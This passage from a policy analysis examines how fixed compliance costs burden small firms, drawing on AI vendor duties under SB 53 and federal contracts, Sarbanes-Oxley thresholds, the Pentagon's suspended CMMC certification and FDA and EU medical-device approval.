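Suppose a ten-person company builds a chatbot for benefit claims on a large developer's model. It has not trained a model with near 10^26 operations, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act require nothing of it. But when it bids for a federal contract, the budget office's memo requires a model or system card, which only the developer can write. The GSA clause requires notice within seven days of a change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, and the developer may make such a change without telling its customers.

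If the company is a subcontractor that handles government data, the clause applies to it through the prime contractor, whatever the company's revenue or computing power. A cautious prime contractor may add its own demands. The small vendor then has duties that legislators deliberately exempted it from, while the developer, which could meet them most cheaply, may not be a party to the contract.

One state law, SB 53, helps the vendor by requiring the developer to publish a report on each new frontier model. A system card with the required information satisfies this rule, and the vendor can give the agency the same document at no cost. Agencies could go further and accept a developer's published evidence for every product built on its model, so that small vendors would have to document only their own additions.

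### What companies do near a threshold

American stock market rules show how firms respond when duties begin at a certain size. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) studied three thresholds in a company's public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies below $25 million could disclose less. Those below $75 million did not need an outside auditor to attest to their internal controls, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate accounting, otherwise required. From 2012, newly listed companies below $700 million received a wider set of exemptions.

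In each case unusually many companies sat just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. The pattern was absent in years when the threshold did not apply. Companies kept their float down by paying out more to shareholders, and tended to release bad news in the quarter when float was measured. They borrowed to replace the equity, and their investment did not change.

Ewens and colleagues used the extra debt to estimate what the rules cost companies. A company slightly above a threshold can get under it by borrowing a little more, while one far above it would have to borrow so much that complying is cheaper. At some point in between, the two options cost a company the same, so the cost of its excess borrowing equals its cost of compliance. For the $75 million threshold, a company at that point would otherwise have had a float of about $95 million, and the implied compliance cost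 was $122,000 a year. For the $700 million threshold, the implied cost was about $710,000 a year. These figures are net of any benefit the company gets from complying, such as cheaper capital.

In the 2024 journal version, Ewens and colleagues put the total cost for the median listed company at 4.3 percent of its market value. Small companies bear the heaviest burden relative to their size. A company ten times larger pays less than three times as much. In the mid-1990s, companies with a $10 million float spent 10.5 percent of their operating earnings on these rules, compared with 0.13 percent for those with a $1 billion float.

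The number of listed American companies has fallen from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to around 4,000, and businesses often blame regulation. The study attributes only 7.3 percent of the fall in new listings to regulatory costs, and Columbia Business School's summary points to the growth of private funding as a likelier cause. The exemptions for smaller companies seem to have worked. Many candidates for listing were small enough to be exempt, and abolishing Sarbanes-Oxley would have raised the yearly chance that a venture-backed company went public only from 0.95 to 0.96 percent.

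By the 2022 paper's estimates, that yearly chance would have been 1.4 percent without any of the estimated costs, nearly 50 percent higher than it was. The costs explain little of the decline only because the rate before 2000 was far higher, around 7 percent on the paper's figures. A rule can therefore be a minor cause of a shrinking market and still deter many newcomers. The costs did not drive listed companies out, probably because those companies had already paid much of them, just as incumbents with certificates have already paid much of the cost of assurance.

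AI companies would find it harder to stay below the American thresholds in this way. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold, so splitting a company does not help, and few developers would give up sales to stay under it.

### How much of the bill is new

Some of the reported burden is the cost of meeting older duties. Many defense contractors, for instance, had to meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity requirements before it began certifying compliance. If a new audit shows that a firm never met those requirements, the cost of catching up should be attributed to the older duty. American regulators noticed this with Sarbanes-Oxley. First-year costs included "deferred maintenance", such as documentation that companies had neglected, and could fall in the second year.

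Firms may also exaggerate their compliance costs. In surveys, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 a year for the internal-control rules, about four times what Ewens and colleagues inferred from firms' behavior at the $75 million line. Part of the gap arises because the surveyed companies were mostly larger than those near the line and reported costs without subtracting benefits. But Ewens and colleagues also note that firms have a motive to overstate costs when they want relief. Regulators can underestimate costs by missing those that are never invoiced, such as time taken from product work or secrets revealed to competitors.

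According to SB 53's findings, the largest AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, so the new paperwork adds little to their costs. A newcomer that has never written a framework has to bear the full cost of producing one. The argument that these duties are nothing new is therefore strongest for the large developers, which could most easily afford them anyway.

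### The cost beside a training run

The best-known estimates of AI compliance costs come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. The total is at most €14,500, or about 8.5 percent of the system's cost.

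The supporting study that the Commission ordered gave much larger figures. A company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The upper figure plus a year's maintenance is €401,000, which matches the "up to €400,000" still cited. The 17 percent surcharge on development costs comes from the same study and applies to a firm that was not already doing any of the required work. Writers in 2025 were still repeating figures that predate the act's final text, and the Omnibus has since reduced the paperwork those figures cover.

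If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for €2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about €139 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. That is about 139 times what a vendor with ten employees and a total budget of €1 million a year spends annually.

| Compliance estimate | Share of the training run | Share of the vendor's yearly spending |
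|---|---|---|
| €14,500 (one system, high estimate) | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| €401,000 (new quality system, high estimate, with one year's maintenance) | 0.3% | 40% |

The European estimates concern applications. Testing a leading model for the dangers listed in SB 53, such as help with biological weapons, costs much more, but even a €5 million testing program would add less than 4 percent to the cost of the training run. Computing is a far higher barrier than paperwork for anyone who wants to train such a model.

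The burden on the vendor depends on which row applies. It can cover €14,500 with one modest contract, but at a 10 percent margin it would need about €4 million in sales to recover €401,000. Quality management accounts for nearly all of the difference, so the Omnibus rule that it be proportionate to a firm's size matters more to such a vendor than any computing threshold. Assessors have not yet shown how much less they will require of a firm with ten employees than of one with ten thousand.

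## Defense: the cybersecurity certification the Pentagon suspended

Under the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), outside assessors check how contractors, including AI companies, protect sensitive information. A firm with ten employees must meet the same standard as one with ten thousand if it handles the same kind of information. In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, mainly because of their cost to small firms. They were due to become a condition of many contracts four months later.

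### The duty behind the certificate

CMMC checks whether contractors meet a security standard that already existed. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors to apply 110 security controls if they keep "controlled unclassified information" on their own systems, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Such information, for example the specifications of a weapon part, is not secret, but the government restricts it by law or policy. The controls come from SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and include staff training, two-factor login and monitoring for risks. They apply to small suppliers too, because a small firm may hold critical data or connect to a larger company's network.

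For years the government mostly took contractors' word that they complied with cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the required controls consistently. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

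Ten firms is a small sample, but all of them failed. If they had been drawn at random, the chance of that would be below 5 percent unless at least 74 percent of contractors fell short (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Research contractors may differ from machine shops or software vendors, however, and a firm is in violation whether it misses one of the 110 controls or fifty. The review is therefore good evidence that self-assessment was unreliable, but weaker evidence of how insecure contractors were.

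Self-assessment also gives firms a reason not to report gaps, since a firm that admits one may lose work to a rival that doesn't. The main deterrent is legal liability. MORSE Corp settled for $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation for $875,000 over false statements about their cybersecurity, and Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* notes that a firm is liable for a false certification even if it is never hacked. But the deterrent depends on someone discovering the false statement. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, told the Pentagon that outside assessment was the only workable long-term solution.

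### Three levels and four phases

The Pentagon announced the first version of CMMC in 2019. It planned to try the requirement on up to 15 purchases in fiscal 2021, but had included it in none when GAO reviewed the program that year. This was partly because of delays in certifying assessors. After complaints about cost and complexity, the Pentagon cut the number of levels, allowed more self-assessment and completed the revised program rule in October 2024.

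| Level | Information the firm handles | Security controls | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information from an ordinary government contract | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defense-related; otherwise the firm itself |
| 3 | Controlled information critical to priority programs | The same 110 plus 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessment center, every three years |

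At Levels 2 and 3 a company must also affirm every year that it still complies.

The rollout was planned in four phases, each starting on or around November 10. Only Phase I, which began in 2025 and relied on self-assessments, has taken effect. Phase II, in 2026, would have required many Level 2 firms to pass an outside assessment to win a contract. Level 3 reviews were to follow in 2027, and in 2028 the scheme was to apply to every covered contract, including extensions of existing ones.

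### Two estimates of the cost

The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first Level 2 outside assessment. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessment firm, and the other $71,000 would cover the company's own work preparing for the assessment, documenting its controls and taking part.

The U.S. Small Business Administration (SBA) put the cost at up to $593,800. Regulatory Oversight (2026), a legal blog, describes this as the cost of third-party certification, but CSIS treats it as a total that also includes fixing weak security. A company might need to add new login tools, encryption or a separate network for sensitive files, and then pay for licenses, monitoring and security staff every year.

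The Pentagon left the cost of putting the controls in place out of its estimate. *CMMC FAQs*, from the Pentagon's chief information officer, explains that existing contracts already required the controls. This is fair for a company that has handled controlled information since 2017. But a company bidding for its first such contract never had that duty, and must pay for both the controls and the assessment before it can earn anything. CSIS similarly notes that incumbents' networks may already comply. MITRE supported the program but warned that the cost of putting the controls in place had been substantially underestimated.

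The $102,000 is therefore an estimate of the assurance burden, while the $593,800 is a rough estimate of what a firm with poor security must spend to become eligible.

### How much defense work a firm needs to break even

A Level 2 certificate generally lasts three years. To recover a cost C from profits over that time, a firm with profit margin m needs annual defense sales of

S = C ÷ (3 × m)

The Pentagon's figure of $102,000 over three years comes to $34,000 a year. A firm with a 10% profit margin needs $340,000 in annual sales to earn that much. At the SBA's figure of about $197,900 a year, it needs about $1.98 million.

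| Cost to recover | Cost per year | Sales needed at 5% margin | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor's fee only, $31,000 | $10,300 | $207,000 | $103,000 | $69,000 |
| Whole assessment, $102,000 | $34,000 | $680,000 | $340,000 | $227,000 |
| Assessment and security work, $593,800 | $197,900 | $3.96 million | $1.98 million | $1.32 million |

Only sales that require the certificate count toward recovering its cost. At the Pentagon's cost figure and a 10 percent margin, a company with $5 million in defense revenue, of which $300,000 involves controlled information, would lose money by certifying and would do better to give up the $300,000. Because only winning bids produce sales, under the entry condition set out earlier, a firm that wins a quarter of its bids would have to bid on $1.36 million of work a year to expect $340,000 in sales, or on $7.9 million to expect $1.98 million.

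Firms may be able to pass some of the cost of compliance on to the government by building it into their rates. In Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), Pentagon official Stacy Bostjanick expected contractors to do this and warned that program costs would rise. Firms that the government reimburses for their costs may be able to charge for security directly, but those with fixed-price contracts have to put the expense into their next bid, where they compete on price.

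That puts small firms at a disadvantage. To recover $34,000 a year, a company with $1 million in annual defense sales must charge 3.4 percent more, and to recover $197,900 it must charge almost 20 percent more. For a company with $50 million in sales, the same amounts come to 0.07 and 0.4 percent. A large company's network costs more to secure and assess, so the true gap is smaller, but the large company's costs would have to be 50 times higher to close it.

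The three-year period also makes the SBA figure look worse than it is, because some equipment will outlast the first certificate. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans for one-time costs. If the $491,800 difference between the two estimates were all one-time spending that lasted ten years, and the firm repeated the $102,000 assessment every three years, its yearly cost would drop to about $83,200 before interest and its break-even sales to about $832,000. These figures are too optimistic, since the total includes yearly bills such as monitoring, but they show how far loans could help a firm whose main problem is paying up front. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already run grant programs that can pay for CMMC work.

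### Too few assessors

GAO reported that as of December 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead an assessment. Another 14 firms had passed their own security assessment and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. A Pentagon center assesses these firms, so the supply of private assessors depends partly on a government office.

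One Pentagon paperwork estimate assumed 10,942 Level 2 certifications by outside assessors a year, a number that a commenter disputes in the DoD *Responses to Public Comment*. At that rate, each of the 92 firms would have to do about 119 a year, and each lead assessor about 38, or one every ten days. Contractors would face delays and higher fees, since scarce assessors can charge more. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a trade association, told the Pentagon that the shortage was raising the cost of certification. Experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the program needed thousands of assessors.

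GAO criticized the Pentagon for having no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. Officials said assessor capacity was outside their control and that senior leaders could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the assessments. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks.

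This shortage is temporary in principle, but it can do lasting harm. Assessment firms hire when they expect steady demand, and a suspension reduces that demand. If the Pentagon restarts the program, it may face the same shortage.

### Prime contractors that ask for more than the rules do

The Pentagon expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, which requires a firm to check itself against 15 controls. It estimated that assessments would cost from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type, so a firm's cost depends heavily on its level.

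Prime contractors have increasingly demanded Level 2 from subcontractors whose work does not currently involve controlled information. CSIS describes this as a kind of insurance. The prime contractor may need to share controlled information later, and is at risk if a subcontractor cannot protect that information. Demanding a higher level costs the prime contractor little because the subcontractor pays for it, so the prime has little reason to ask only for the level the work requires. Some Pentagon program offices also included Level 2 assessments in their solicitations in early 2026, before Phase II required them.

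Camejo (2026), in *Handing Pre-Contract FCI and CUI*, describes a related mistake. Some contractors have required potential subcontractors to show CMMC compliance before sharing the information needed for a quote, although CMMC does not apply before a contract is signed. A small firm then has to certify just to find out whether the job is worth bidding on.

Poor government labeling adds to the problem. If an agency marks ordinary files as controlled, the assessment covers more of a supplier's computers and employees. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that contractors complained to the Pentagon about inconsistent marking. Better labels and narrower demands from prime contractors would lower the cost for many small firms without weakening any security control.

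### The July suspension and its reasons

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later milestones of CMMC. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that the program was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base rapidly and that its burden was often prohibitive (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, blamed "paralyzing costs", and SBA administrator Kelly Loeffler called the program an "untenable barrier". The SBA's $593,800 estimate was a key part of the case for the suspension.

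Contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations "as soon as practicable", and from existing contracts before the next extension or at the next routine change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The 110 controls, the duty to report cyber incidents and the Phase I self-assessments remain in force. The government still evaluates some contractors itself.

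The suspension therefore removes only part of the cost that officials cited as a reason for it. Even if it saved a firm the entire $102,000, that would be about 17 percent of the SBA's $593,800 figure, and the assessor's fee alone is about 5 percent of that figure. A firm that skips the remaining work because no assessor is coming breaks its contract. Ramish and Prince warned that the pause could increase firms' risk under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly making false claims for government money. With no assessor to find mistakes first, a company's own statement is the main record of its compliance.

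The suspension also reduced the reward for acting early, since companies that had already paid for an assessment lost an advantage over those that had waited. If the Pentagon sets a new date, some firms will probably wait because they expect another delay.

### What the industry told the Pentagon

The Pentagon asked companies for their views and received more than 1,100 responses by mid-August. Davies said in September that over half supported the pause, SC Media reported. Respondents chose whether to reply, and some were groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance, according to DefenseScoop, so these figures do not measure how many contractors hold each view.

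On October 26 Federal News Network reported on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. Of these, 509 came from defense firms, about a quarter of 1 percent of the roughly 200,000 companies in the Pentagon's supplier base. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a cybersecurity vendor's account of that article, lists frequent complaints about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needs protection. Some respondents also raised concerns about the outside assessment. Licenses and specialized systems are mostly costs of meeting the standard. Documentation is part of the assurance burden, although a firm that assesses itself honestly needs much of it too.

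These responses weaken the case for the suspension more than the case for reform. If the main expense is the 110 controls, removing the assessor mostly helps firms that do not comply. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* likewise attributes the halt partly to companies' difficulty in meeting standards that already applied. Small firms could still reasonably object to the $71,000 of preparation, since an expense can push a company out of the defense market even if it is not the largest one.

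Few of the parties to this argument are neutral. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer and an early leader of CMMC, argued against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the assessors, defended the program but accepted changes to cut its cost. The trade association that complained about the assessor shortage backed the pause. Its members, which sold more than $170 billion of goods and services to the government in fiscal 2025, include large contractors that could have afforded certification more easily than their small rivals. At least in public, these contractors were not asking for the barrier that Stigler's theory predicts incumbents will seek.

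### What the task force proposed

The Pentagon gave its CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the program. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that the group had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The options, as Hive Systems summarizes them, would affect different parts of the bill:

- More consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of controlled information and clearer rules on which systems need protection would reduce wasted work.
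- Accepting evidence from other cybersecurity frameworks would spare firms from proving the same control twice.
- Changing the time that firms have to fix certain gaps could let more of them qualify before every control is in place.
- Moving to the 2024 revision of the NIST standard would update the controls but require new training and assessment materials, which, officials told GAO, could take up to a year.
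- A narrower restart of Phase II would keep outside assessments for some contracts.

The narrower restart comes closest to answering both complaints, since it would reserve audits for the most sensitive work. But it would need accurate labels, because officials could not otherwise identify that work. By October 30, less than two weeks before Phase II was originally due to begin, the Pentagon had approved none of these changes and set no new deadline.

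### Did small firms leave?

iTnews' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) has a headline that reflects a common belief, but there is little evidence for or against it. Outside assessments never became a general requirement. Any firm that left because of them did so in anticipation, or because a prime contractor or program office had demanded one early. GAO listed small firms' withdrawal in March 2026 as a risk that the Pentagon had not planned for. It did not report that it had happened.

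The number of small defense suppliers was falling long before CMMC. In 2021 GAO reported that the number of small businesses winning Pentagon contracts fell by 43 percent between fiscal 2011 and 2020, while the money going to small businesses rose by about 15 percent, so the average per firm roughly doubled (1.15 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 2.0). The Pentagon's first CMMC rule cannot have caused the decline, because it took effect on November 30, 2020, two months after that period ended. The 110 controls might have contributed in the last few years, but contractors did not have to meet them for most of the period. Mergers and larger contracts are among the other possible causes.

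The trend makes simple before-and-after counts misleading. A 43 percent fall over nine years is about 6 percent a year. At that rate, the number of small contractors would fall by nearly 12 percent in the two years after any new rule, even if the rule had no effect, and critics could blame the rule for the whole decline.

Companies that want relief have a motive to exaggerate when surveyed about their plans, as they had in the Sarbanes-Oxley cost surveys. A survey can show which costs worry small suppliers, but counting exits requires records of which firms stopped bidding.

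### What a causal study would need

A study of CMMC's effect on competition would need to compare work that required a certificate with similar work that did not, before and after the requirement began. The estimated effect is the change in bids per contract on the covered work minus the change on the other work. Suppose bids per contract fell from 4.0 to 3.2 on work involving controlled information and from 3.0 to 2.7 on other defense work. The estimated effect of the rule would be a loss of 0.5 bids per contract, which is the 0.8 drop on the covered work minus the 0.3 general decline.

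This comparison works only if both kinds of work would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers could check using the years before 2025. The rule may also have affected the comparison group, because prime contractors have demanded Level 2 from firms with no controlled information. If some of those firms left too, the study would underestimate the effect. Researchers would also have to allow for firms that left early because they expected Phase II.

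Suitable data on subcontractors, the firms most exposed to excessive demands from prime contractors, would be hard to find. Federal records cover subcontractors poorly, and they give the number of offers on each contract but name only the winner. The study would have to follow individual firms through bid records and prime contractors' supplier lists, and distinguish existing suppliers that left from firms that never tried to enter.

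It would also need data on how secure the departing firms were, since the program is meant to remove firms that never applied the 110 controls. Firms' own scores are a weak guide, given the inspector general's findings, but government spot-check results could help.

Some program offices required outside assessments in early 2026, but under the suspension contracting officers had to remove the requirement after July 13. If the number of bidders on those offices' contracts then rose compared with similar work that never had the requirement, this would be direct evidence that the assessments had kept firms away. However, the program offices chose which contracts to cover early, and they may have chosen the most sensitive ones, for which few companies can compete anyway.

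## Medical devices: approval costs and who can bear them

The Pentagon suspended its CMMC certificate before anyone could measure its effect on the number of suppliers. Medical devices have a longer record, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated them by risk since 1976. It has several times moved whole types of device from heavier requirements to lighter ones, and economists have compared those types with others whose rules did not change.

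### Routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. For most Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, the maker only has to register its facility. Makers of Class II devices usually file a 510(k) to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Class III devices, the riskiest, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval (PMA), which Sertkaya, Jessup and DeVries (2019) describe as the FDA's most stringent device application. The maker must supply clinical evidence, normally from trials on patients. In 2009 the FDA cleared about 3,000 devices through the 510(k) route and approved 15 original PMA applications.

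A markedly new device starts in Class III even if it is fairly safe, because nothing on the market resembles it. Since 1997, makers of such devices have been able to ask for a lower class through a "De Novo" request.

The FDA charges for each application. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists these fees:

| Application | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
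|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| PMA | $636,732 | $159,183 |

Under the fiscal 2026 rules, a company could qualify for the small-business fee if it and its affiliates had gross receipts below $100 million. If those receipts were below $30 million, the FDA could waive the fee for the company's first premarket application (Lachman Consultants, 2025). Most firms also pay $13,785 a year to register each site, with no automatic discount. The FDA can waive the registration fee for a small business in financial hardship, but not for the initial registration, when a newcomer is likely to have the least money. Under plans for the next fee program, due to start in late 2027, the FDA would drop the hardship test for qualifying American small businesses.

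The 75 percent discount is an unusually direct way to reduce fixed costs. CMMC had no equivalent, so small contractors paid the assessor's market price.

### What the evidence costs

Fees are a small part of the cost of approval. For *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), Makower, Meer and Denend asked device companies how long each stage of development took and how much they spent per month during it. Bringing a 510(k) device from concept to clearance cost an average of $31 million, including $24 million in stages that depended on the FDA. The average for a PMA device was $94 million, including $75 million in such stages.

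Researchers still cite these figures, but they come from an industry with a stake in the results. A device makers' association and a venture capital association sent out the survey, and Makower ran a device company and worked for a venture fund. The response rate was 31 percent among the device association's members and 17 percent among the roughly 750 companies that the venture funds might have reached. Makower and colleagues acknowledge that companies with complaints may have been more willing to respond, though they report that some declined because they feared retribution from the FDA. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but not the method.

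The method also counts everything a company spent during a stage, including salaries and rent it might have paid anyway. The 510(k) average of $31 million cannot be typical of all clearances. If each of the 3,000 devices cleared in 2009 had cost that much, the total would have been $93 billion, three-quarters of the $123 billion of products that the American industry shipped in 2006. The 204 companies in the survey were mostly small start-ups, with a median of 33 employees, and Makower and colleagues concede that they were probably developing new technologies that needed clinical data. The average is therefore a rough guide to what a start-up spends on a novel product, but much too high for a company making a minor change to an existing one.

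The survey is more useful on the cost of delay. Respondents reported spending more than $740,000 for each month in the PMA process, which is more than the entire standard fee. They reported spending more than $520,000 a month on a 510(k), about 18 times the 510(k) fee. A start-up with no other product has to pay its staff while it waits, so cutting a few months from a review would help it more than abolishing the fee.

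### The first firm with a new kind of device

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first company with a new type of high-risk device spent 34 percent longer in the approval process than the next one. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. At the survey's monthly spending rate, the extra months would cost the first company more than $5 million. In drug markets, by contrast, the first entrant is approved about a week faster.

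Stern, whose data cover approvals from 1977 to 2007, tested two explanations for the delay in an earlier version of the study. One was that reviewers needed time to understand an unfamiliar technology. But the FDA sometimes gives a familiar technology a new product code because its design has changed. It approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984, and from 1997 it put some newer models under new codes. The first device in each new code still waited longer for approval, although reviewers already knew how defibrillators worked. Once Stern accounted for new codes, technological novelty did not explain any more of the delay.

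The other explanation was that nobody had written down what an application should contain. Makers of drug-coated stents, the small metal tubes that hold an artery open, began applying in 2002, but the FDA did not publish its criteria for them until 2008, after five had applied. Across nine types of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, once the agency had published such guidance. The sample is small, and some of the fall may come from the FDA's growing experience with a device, since it tends to write guidance after gaining that experience. Still, written criteria look like a cheap way to reduce the assurance burden without lowering the standard. A contractor trying to work out what GSA means by "unsolicited ideological content" is in a position closer to that of the stent makers before 2008.

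Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, they made up between 6.9 and 17.2 percent of pioneers in devices, compared with 36.4 to 54.5 percent in drugs. Stern interprets this as a sign that going first costs relatively more for firms short of money. The shares alone cannot prove it, because large companies often buy device start-ups as they mature, so a small firm's invention may reach the FDA under a large firm's name. These acquisitions still matter for competition, since the start-up never becomes an independent supplier.

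### What happened when the FDA asked for less

The strongest evidence on entry comes from *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025), which studied device types that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class on its own initiative. Twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, went from Class III to Class II, so their makers could file a 510(k) instead of a PMA. Another 56 went from Class II to Class I, which generally freed their makers from premarket review.

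Rogers compared each reclassified device type with types that had similar records beforehand, types that treated similar ailments, and types that the FDA reclassified later. Before the change, the reclassified types and the comparison groups had followed similar trends. Except for patents in the first column, the estimates below come from the first comparison, which Rogers prefers.

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
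|---|---|---|
| New firms entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Patents | Up at least 140% across the comparisons | Up 62%, but not statistically significant |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No significant change, though hospitalizations may have risen | Hospitalizations down by more than half |

The 600 percent increase was from a low base. Before reclassification, an average of 0.1 firms a year filed their first ever device application in one of these types, and afterwards about 0.7 did. So a newcomer arrived about every 17 months instead of every ten years. Some probably brought products they already sold in Europe, but that still gave American buyers more choice.

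The lighter rules helped inexperienced firms most. Rogers measured experience by the total approval delay a company had already been through. After the move to Class II, device submissions rose by about 850 percent among the least experienced quarter of firms and by about 50 percent among the most experienced. Firms evidently retain what they learn from getting through a review, which gives incumbents an advantage that a fee discount does not remove.

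Rogers attributes the fall in injuries after the move to Class I mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, when most of these changes happened, makers of cleared Class II devices had substantial legal protection against injury claims, and the move to Class I removed it. Safety improved more at large firms, which have assets to lose, than at small ones, which can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy. When the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, their makers had already lost this protection, and safety did not change. The increase in entry is therefore less clearly beneficial, because lighter rules attract small firms, which lawsuits deter least. Rogers suggests requiring such firms to carry liability insurance so that insurers would monitor them.

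The FDA chose these types because their records suggested they were relatively safe, so the results do not show what would happen to a random device. The price estimate rests on the 15 types that Rogers could link to particular procedures, with the help of a language model. When medical coders made the links instead, the price fall was less than half as large. The estimates also changed between drafts. Rogers (2023) reported a tenfold rise in new entry for the first group, a 200 percent rise for the second, and a price fall of 25 percent. In both drafts, more firms entered and small, inexperienced firms gained most, which are the findings that matter for a bidder pool.

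Reclassification tended to improve safety only for device types that had been on the market for a long time, about 30 years for a move from Class III to II and 63 years for a move from Class II to I. These thresholds are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered cases, but large language models are far younger than either.

### How much testing is best

For newer and riskier products, the best evidence comes from Grennan and Town's (2020) study of coronary stents, *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. Europe used to require much less clinical testing than the United States before makers could sell a stent. European doctors therefore got new models earlier than American doctors, but with less trial evidence, and had to learn which ones worked by using them.

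Grennan and Town used this difference to estimate a model of how much testing a regulator should require. Each extra month of testing gives buyers more information about a stent's quality and protects patients from bad stents, but it also delays good ones and raises the cost of entry, so fewer products reach the market. They found that without any information from testing, the risk would shut the market down, much as in Akerlof's market for used cars. American requirements were close to the best level by their measure. Europe could have increased the total benefit from stents by about 20 percent by requiring more testing before sale.

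This estimate concerns one type of device, and the best level depends on the model's assumptions about how doctors learn and how much they fear risk. The estimate is consistent with Rogers's results, because testing is worth most when buyers know little about a product. Doctors in the 1990s had decades of experience with ventilator tubing and very little with drug-coated stents. In a post on an LSE blog, the two economists noted that the European Union had since rewritten its rules to require more clinical information. Their model supported that change but left out whether Europe had enough people to review the information.

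### Europe's shortage of certifying bodies

In the EU, private organizations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk medical devices, and most devices have no central regulator like the FDA. National authorities must approve these bodies. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, demanded more clinical evidence and made notified bodies qualify again under stricter rules. It also required manufacturers to recertify devices they were already selling.

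The EU's certification system could not move all existing medical devices to the new regulation in time. In January 2023 the European Commission counted 36 notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, approved under the new regulation. About 22,800 certificates from the old system were still valid in April 2022, most of them due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU responded in March 2023 by extending the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

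These official counts show a queue like the one that threatened the Pentagon's program, but they also show that many manufacturers had not applied at all. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because one new certificate can replace several old ones, but a shortage of reviewers alone would have left more applications waiting. Some companies were probably unready, and others had decided that an old product was not worth recertifying.

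Evidence on withdrawn products is weaker. In trade association surveys, many members said they planned to drop devices, but, as with defense contractors, these plans don't show how many they actually withdrew. The EU's device database became compulsory only in 2026, so officials have no complete record of what was on sale before. Even an accurate count of withdrawals would not separate unsafe products from safe ones that sold too little to cover the cost of approval.

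Figures on waiting times also come from industry. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* cites a repeated survey that put the median time from application to certificate at 19 to 22 months. No one has independently audited the survey, its respondents chose to take part, and some of its figures do not add up. It suggests that much of the wait came before or after the technical review, while the parties prepared the file or issued the certificate. Shortening those steps would not weaken the examination of the device. From January 2028 an EU regulation will require every notified body to publish its median time, which should give better figures than the survey.

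In the 2010 American survey, companies praised Europe for its speed, reporting that it took 7 months to get a European certificate for low- to moderate-risk devices and 11 for high-risk ones. The two surveys measure from different starting points, but Europe has clearly lost much of that advantage. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of research on medical software, found that a lack of regulatory knowledge can also keep software start-ups out of the market, and that acquiring skills for tasks such as monitoring a product after sale adds to their costs.

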